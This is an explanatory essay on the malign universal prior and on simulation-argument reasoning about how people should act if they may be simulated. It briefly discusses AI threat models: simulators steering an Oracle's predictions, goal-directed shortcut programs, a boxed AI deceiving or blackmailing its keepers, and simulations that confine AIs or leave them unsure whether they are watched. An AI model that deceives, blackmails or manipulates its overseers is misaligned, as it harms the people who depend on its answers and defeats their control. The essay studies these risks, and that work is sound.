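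A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers a version of the predictor that a computer could run, at least in principle. It uses only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain time. There is still a limit on how much its total error can exceed that of any program it uses. The length and time limits would usually exclude programs that simulate a universe, including the direct simulation of ours, so the predictor would rely on shortcuts, as scientists do. Another commenter replied that the best shortcut might be a program that reasons for itself and has its own goals. That would be dangerous even if nobody in another universe was involved.

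Matolcsi, Wyeth and Christiano all doubt that the argument matters much in practice. Matolcsi says that probably none of it matters in the real world, at least in the medium term, because there are more ordinary reasons why an honest Oracle is hard to build and risky to trust. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and isn't sure that the question matters for alignment at all. Christiano thinks the argument is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He says that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much cleverer than itself is using its resources badly, and that designers should avoid this for other reasons.

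### Proposed remedies

One proposal, the speed prior, penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long, by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A universe that must run for billions of years before anyone evolves would get less weight, but the penalty grows slowly. With a base-2 logarithm, a program that takes a trillion times as long would be penalised by only about 40 more bits. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argues that even a fast program might save time by searching for a slower program to do part of its work, and that the slower program might have goals.

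People could also make their choice of prior depend on precise historical details. Simulators would have to reproduce those details to know which version they were trying to influence, so they could no longer concentrate on the version that favours them. Xu notes that this fails if simulators can reproduce history using few resources, or if groups favoured by different versions cooperate.

A predictor could instead refuse to answer when its leading explanations disagree. Christiano points out that this works only if the true explanation still has a noticeable share of the weight. If the simulator explanation is 30 bits ahead, it has about 99.9999999% of the weight, and a predictor that refused to answer whenever explanations with the remaining weight disagreed with it would hardly ever answer.

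Kosoy tries to reduce that lead with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory whose hypotheses describe the physical world as a whole and give no special place to the AI's own observations. The direct explanation then no longer needs bits to connect the laws of physics to one camera. Her broader framework is also meant for reasoners too limited to represent the true world exactly. Kosoy says that malign explanations would remain but lose their enormous advantage, and that refusing to answer in doubtful cases could then work. She suspects that an AI and its user would reach the same beliefs if both reasoned this way, but she hasn't proved it.

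Christiano agreed that this removes one advantage but doubted it was enough, because simulators would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions. He would have the AI choose actions by their expected value and use induction only to learn how its choices affect the things it values. Simulations could then dominate the AI's predictions about its own future observations without those predictions controlling what it does. Kosoy said her theory already evaluates policies in a similar way.

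She also doesn't want to exclude simulators altogether. She thinks it would be rational for an AI to reason about them if they explained the exact value of a physical constant and nothing else could.

The last remedy is for people not to base important decisions on such a predictor. A boxed AI has no reason to threaten a keeper who is known to refuse threats. Xu suggests that, similarly, simulators would gain nothing by manipulating the universal prior if all civilisations distrusted it. The people who use the predictor's answers would have to adopt this policy, because a pure predictor only predicts what it will observe and can't adopt the policy itself.

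## What people should do if they may be simulated

The people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may be simulated too. Many of them do this work to protect the far future, which could contain vastly more people than have lived so far. If their world is a simulation that someone will switch off in a few decades, it has no far future to protect. Assigning a substantial probability to being simulated therefore seems to weaken one of their main reasons for doing the work.

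### Help that happens a thousand times

Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that simulations make near-term help more important relative to work on the far future. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of a donor, and 999 of them live in short simulations. She can pay for work that helps people now or that might improve the next billion years. If all her copies choose alike, the near-term help happens 1,000 times, but the far-future work matters only once, in base reality. The far-future work is therefore the better choice only if it does more than 1,000 times as much good there as the near-term help does in each world.

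She gets the same answer if she thinks of herself as one person with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, divides the far-future benefit by 1,000, and counts her near-term help once. If she also multiplied the near-term help by 1,000, she would wrongly raise the threshold to a million.

The two methods can disagree when it is uncertain whether the simulations exist. The table shows how many times more good the far-future work must do to be the better choice.

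| Credence that the 999 simulations exist | Policy evaluation, or SIA | SSA, own choice only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | about 500 | about 2 |
| 1% | about 11 | 1.01 |
| 0.01% | about 1.1 | 1.0001 |

Tomasik prefers to think of himself as all his copies at once, so even a small chance that there are a great many simulations matters to him. People who prioritize the far future reply that there is always some chance we are not simulated, and that the stakes would then be enormous. He grants that this argument might work for someone who considers herself only one of her copies.

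### Whether base reality still dominates

A threshold of 1,000 is not hard to meet if the future could contain 10⁵² people, as Tomasik notes Bostrom has estimated. Tomasik also quotes Michael Vassar's advice that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon. Most people who think this are in mental institutions, but his actions matter a great deal if he is right.

Tomasik's answer is that the number of copies would grow with the stakes. A civilisation with a larger future has more computers, and if it spends a fixed share of them on simulating worlds like ours, it runs more simulations too. He compares the two kinds of work with the formula

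far-future benefit / near-term benefit = T × D / (E/N + F)

Here E is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, and N is the amount that an advanced civilisation's computers would eventually produce. F is the share of N that goes into detailed simulations of planets about to settle space. T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience than the same amount of near-term experience on Earth, because future experience may be more intense or easier to control. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future in the intended direction.

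Tomasik guesses that T is 10,000, D is 1/1,000 and F is one in a million. E/N might be 10⁻³⁰ or less, so this ratio hardly matters unless F is also tiny.

| Share of computing spent on simulating worlds like ours (F) | Far-future benefit compared with near-term benefit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10³¹ times as large |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ times |
| 1 in a million | 10 million times |
| 1% | 1,000 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

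Simulations greatly reduce the advantage of far-future work, but they can't eliminate it with these values of T and D. Near-term help does more good only if T × D is smaller than F. If future experience mattered no more than ours (T = 1) and F were 1%, near-term help would do ten times as much good as far-future work.

The discount D is therefore at least as important as the number of simulations. Tomasik is often only about 53% confident that an action will improve the far future, and he expects later generations to undo much of what people do now. He accepts that preventing extinction may deserve a smaller discount, because its effects are less likely to fade as values change. But he prioritizes reducing suffering and would probably prefer that nobody settled space, so his own far-future work has a goal other than preventing extinction.

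An AI catastrophe could also kill everyone alive today. Preventing one would help people in the near term in every simulation where it would otherwise have happened, so the copies add to the value of safety work as well. The argument is a stronger objection to projects whose only benefits lie centuries ahead. Safety work in a simulation would lose its value only if the simulators were going to end the simulation at about the time of the catastrophe anyway.

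The simulators' world may also be much larger than the universe we see. Matolcsi has suggested showing unaligned AIs a small universe, and someone could have done the same to us. A simulated person who influenced such simulators might affect more than she could if the universe she sees were real.

Tomasik doubts she could make use of this. Simulators who wanted to learn about the universe in general would learn more from an advanced AI than from a world of primates. If they wanted to learn about civilisations, her world would add as little as one response does to a survey of 5,000 people. She also doesn't know which actions would help them, or whether she shares their values.

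### Living for an audience

*How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001) offers more specific advice. Hanson assumes that people want long lives, influence and the good opinion of others, and he guesses the simulators' motives from how people use simulations now. He expects some simulations to be for research, but perhaps the vast majority to be for entertainment.

In Robin Hanson's example, someone in the future has a computer simulate a party at the turn of the millennium so that he can attend as a guest. The simulation contains only the people in the building and perhaps a few others visible from it. If the guest goes out for a walk, the computer may erase the partygoers and create people for the street. A partygoer who knew this would try to keep the guest amused and at the party. She would also have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, since in her simulation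 she will never retire and there is no Ethiopia.

Nobody knows what kind of simulation they may be in, but Hanson thinks that many possible simulations favour the same behaviour. He argues that, all else being equal, people should live more for today and care less about distant others, who may be very simple programs. They should be entertaining, try to take part in pivotal events, and keep the famous people around them interested. They should also make their world look likely to become rich, because the simulators' own history presumably led to great wealth.

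When Hanson discussed the essay on a mailing list in 2001, Hal Finney counted 21 uses of "if" in it and objected that so much depended on what the simulators wanted. Two days later, Mark Walker wrote to Hanson with an example. Experimenters might want to see what happens in worlds where people don't know they are simulated, and end any simulation whose inhabitants find out. In that case, people should act as if they are not simulated.

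Hanson considered the possibility that simulations end when enough people in them become confident that they are simulated. If so, anyone who wants to live long should discourage the idea. But the simulators' real ancestors probably included many people who thought they were simulated, so a similar number of believers in a simulation should be safe, and too few might even be a problem.

### The danger of finding out

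Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that people should worry about both running ancestor simulations and testing whether they are in one. He introduces the first danger with the case of Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate millions of versions of her past life. To prevent endless simulations within simulations, the program ends any version in which Margaret decides to run it. She would love to see the results, but she might be in one of the simulations herself, in which case deciding to run the program would end her simulation.

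Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is real and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it a value of 0. If she runs it, the real Margaret probably did too, so she is probably one of the millions of simulated Margarets and about to be terminated. If she refuses for reasons that the real Margaret shares, nobody ran the program and she is real. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore refuse.

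Causal decision theory gives Margaret no stable answer. Running the program looks more dangerous as she becomes more confident that she will run it, and safer as she becomes more confident that she will refuse. Greene suggests that humanity may be in Margaret's position. If so, it should not run ancestor simulations and should conclude that it is in base reality.

The conclusion holds only if our simulators reason as we do. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues think that aliens are more likely than our descendants to be simulating us, and some aliens might accept the risk. Thomas also denies that running simulations ourselves must raise the odds that we are in one.

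Greene also worries about experiments that test whether we are simulated. In 2012, physicists led by Martin Savage suggested looking for signs of a simulation in the energies of cosmic rays. Greene compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, the player learns very little, and if it does, he dies. Similarly, failing to find a sign is weak evidence that we are real, because simulators could hide the signs. Finding one would change history within the simulation, which might make the simulation useless to the people studying it.

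Let K be the value of discovering that we are simulated, L the loss if the simulators end our world, and t the chance that they would do so after the discovery. If finding nothing is worth nothing, the experiment is worth running only when

K > t × L

The probability that we are simulated doesn't affect the comparison, because both the discovery and the danger arise only if we are. If t, the probability of the danger, is one in a million, the discovery would have to be worth more than 8,000 lives to justify the risk, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

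Greene says this is not a version of Pascal's Wager, since it involves no infinite values and depends on ordinary estimates of t and L. But nobody has good evidence about t. Greene himself mentions that simulators might reward the discovery, or might be running the simulation to see how people respond to it.

People have already run one such experiment, described by Turchin and colleagues, to test whether radiation in base reality causes errors in our computers' memory. If it did, moving a computer underground in our world should not change its error rate, but the rate fell in a shielded bunker. Neither this test nor years of published speculation about simulations has ended the world. That is only weak evidence that testing or discussing the idea is safe, since nobody in a terminated simulation is left to report it.

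### What the simulation might be for

Turchin and colleagues try to work out which kind of simulation we would probably be in by listing reasons to run simulations and guessing how many each reason would require.

| Purpose | Their guess at the number of simulations |
|---|---|
| Confining an early AI in a virtual world | 10 to thousands |
| Letting a boxed AI deceive or blackmail its keepers | 10 to thousands |
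| Making dangerous AIs unsure whether they are simulated | perhaps trillions |
| Working out human values by simulating people | a few |
| Bringing back the dead | possibly one |

They also expect simulations that need little computing power to outnumber those that need a lot. By their estimates, simulating every atom in the observable universe in real time might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, but simulating a single mind would take only 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰. They conclude that we are most likely to be in a simulation that needs little computing power, centres on one observer or a few, was made for research or entertainment, and is set just before the arrival of superintelligent AI.

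They still consider a simulation that brings back the dead a serious possibility, although it might need to run only once. They speculate that a simulation counts for more if it uses more energy, so a kind AI could make people more likely to find themselves in this simulation by using more energy to run it.

Except in that case, they expect our simulation to end within tens to hundreds of years. They think the most likely cause is that it will need too much computing power, because a superintelligent AI created inside it would probably start running its own simulations. The simulators might also have learned what they wanted by then. Bostrom had similarly suggested in a 2001 message to Hanson's mailing list that simulators might often end simulations that had begun to use a lot of computing power.

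They suggest that simulators studying how civilisations end might cover about 150 years, from the start of the twentieth century to the arrival of superintelligent AI, which would put the end at around 2050. They add that someone at a random moment in a simulation should expect about half its length to remain. Both methods rely on guessing the simulation's length from what the simulators might want, rather than measuring it.

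Guesses about the simulators' motives also lead to conflicting advice. If they would shut down a simulation that used too much computing, people should delay advanced AI. If they are waiting to see which AI we build, delay might also keep the simulation running, and a commenter on a post called *Our Reality* suggested pausing AI for that reason. But simulators with a fixed budget might stop before we finished, and those who wanted entertainment might get bored. Someone who thinks she may be simulated can act on that possibility only if she has reason to think one motive is more common than the others.

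The possibility of being simulated can make even simple near-term help uncertain. Tomasik imagines monitoring wildlife on a hectare of land to reduce suffering there by 10%. He supposes a 50% chance that the simulators already model the animals in detail, in which case the monitoring helps, and a 5% chance that the monitoring forces them to start modeling the animals in detail, which would create 90% of the usual suffering where there had been almost none. The expected benefit is 5% of the usual suffering and the expected harm is 4.5%, so they nearly cancel.

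Walker's advice to act as if we are not simulated is sounder than the rest. It has no downside if the world is real, and it suits any simulators who want an accurate copy of a real civilisation. Following Greene's warning about experiments also sacrifices little, if the experiments have little other value. Hanson's advice to care less about distant people is much riskier, because those people would suffer if it were wrong.

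### Is living just before advanced AI a clue?

If superintelligent AI arrives soon, people alive today live at an unusual moment. They number about eight billion, or 8% of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. If simulators simulated only this period, all simulated people would live in it, so finding oneself in it would multiply the odds of being simulated by about 12. If they simulated every period in proportion to its population, finding oneself in this one would not change the odds.

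The choice of reference class can remove most of the effect. Turchin and colleagues point out that a seventeenth-century peasant could not have wondered about computer simulations. If the class includes only people who could have wondered about them, nearly all its members so far are alive today, so it is not surprising to be living now.

They apply the same test to people who work on preventing global catastrophes, and guess that there are about 1,000 of them. That is one in eight million of everyone alive. But if the reference class includes only people who take the simulation argument seriously, and there are 100,000 of those (an invented figure), the share is one in a hundred. Having such a job is then much weaker evidence that someone is simulating only the people who matter to the outcome.

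In 2010, Wei Dai suggested that people think of themselves as all their copies, simulated and real. He has since given simulations more weight, and in 2025 he considered influencing the world through his simulated copies about as important as influencing it through his real ones. He now thinks some universes probably have vastly more computing power than ours, and that simulators could have many motives besides interest in their ancestors, such as acausal trade or curiosity about aliens. He also thinks he has been lucky in ways that are more likely if he is simulated.

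His remaining reason is that humanity is handling the arrival of AI badly, which makes influencing base reality less valuable to him but is not evidence that he is simulated. His luck is evidence only if simulators favour lucky people, since some people would be lucky in an unsimulated world too. In practice, he treats possible simulators as an additional audience for his writing.

*Our Reality* proposes that an unaligned AI spreading through space might simulate many species like ours, up to the point where they build a superintelligent AI, to learn what other superintelligent AIs it might meet. It could then decide how much to spend on weapons and perhaps bargain with those AIs in advance. The post says this would explain why we live just before that point, why we see no aliens, and why nobody prevents our suffering. In 2001, Robert Bradbury had suggested to Hanson that simulators might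 want to see how civilisations fail at this stage.

The post predicts that the simulation will end or restart once we lose control to a superintelligent AI or make sure we never build one. Surviving well past that point would show that the prediction was wrong, but nobody inside the simulation could see the prediction come true. The post also predicts that the simulation has faults that some people might notice, but that people who work on AI will be less likely than others to notice or accept one. A lack of reported faults from AI researchers therefore wouldn't favor this explanation over the ordinary one, which also predicts none.

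The post acknowledges that an AI might be able to predict its rivals without simulating anyone, or with simulations that contain no conscious people. Some commenters thought simulating the whole Earth would involve far too much detail for predicting rivals. Another noted that an AI with good goals would also want to know about its rivals, so this motive doesn't show that the simulator is unaligned.

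Other motives for running a simulation predict different lives. A simulation run for entertainment should contain plenty of adventure, while one run to bring back the dead should reproduce a person's real life, however dull, until it ends. One run by kind simulators should lack the worst suffering. Someone can find a motive to fit almost any life, so if she chooses it after looking at her own, the fit is not evidence that she is simulated. She would have to say in advance how common each motive is and what it predicts, then compare the chance of a life like hers across all of them with its chance in base reality.

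### Does being human make superintelligence less likely?

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if superintelligent AIs were going to have most of the conscious experience in the universe, we should be surprised to find ourselves human.

Ordinary SSA has trouble with this argument because animals greatly outnumber people, so being human is already surprising if every conscious creature belongs to the reference class and counts equally. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind having it. He compares this to the surface of the Earth, which is mostly water though countries outnumber oceans. With this weighting, human experience could be fairly typical now, but a superintelligent AI's mind would count for much more than ours.

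He assumes that people who created one such AI would end up with many, and that these AIs would have most of the experiences that ever occur. Since we should expect our own experience to be typical, he concludes that we will probably not create one.

Suppose someone starts with a 50% credence that superintelligence will arrive. Suppose also that humans have 10% of all experience, weighted by size, if it doesn't arrive, and one millionth if it does. The credence she ends up with depends on how she counts.

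| Rule | Human share without superintelligence | Human share with it | New credence in superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, weighted by size of mind, all conscious beings | 10% | 1 in a million | 0.001% |
| SSA, every mind equal, all conscious beings | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion | about 50% |
| SSA, weighted by size of mind, only humans | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| SIA | not needed | not needed | 50% |

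The second row applies only if the AIs are few compared with animals. Without the weighting, adding the AIs hardly changes how unusual humans are. In the third row, the AIs don't belong to the reference class, so their experience is irrelevant. Pereira argues for the widest possible class because he is asking why we are ourselves instead of any other conscious being.

Under SIA, the argument fails whatever the weighting. SIA raises the probability of the world with superintelligence because that world contains more experience, and this exactly cancels the smaller chance of being human there. Only the number of people in our position still matters, and it is the same in both worlds.

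If a superintelligent AI ran 1,000 simulations of humanity, the world with that AI would contain 1,001 times as many people like us as the world without it. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), this would raise the credence that superintelligence arrives from 50% to 99.9%. Pereira considers simulations only as a way for human-like minds to keep a large share of all experience, and doubts there would be enough simulations for that.

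Even someone who accepts Pereira's weighting and reference class has little reason to stop working on AI safety. Pereira doesn't identify anything that would prevent superintelligence, and he mentions that we might destroy ourselves first. He also assumes the AIs would be conscious. An unaligned AI with no experiences could kill everyone without making human experience any less typical, so his argument is no reason to think such an AI won't be built.
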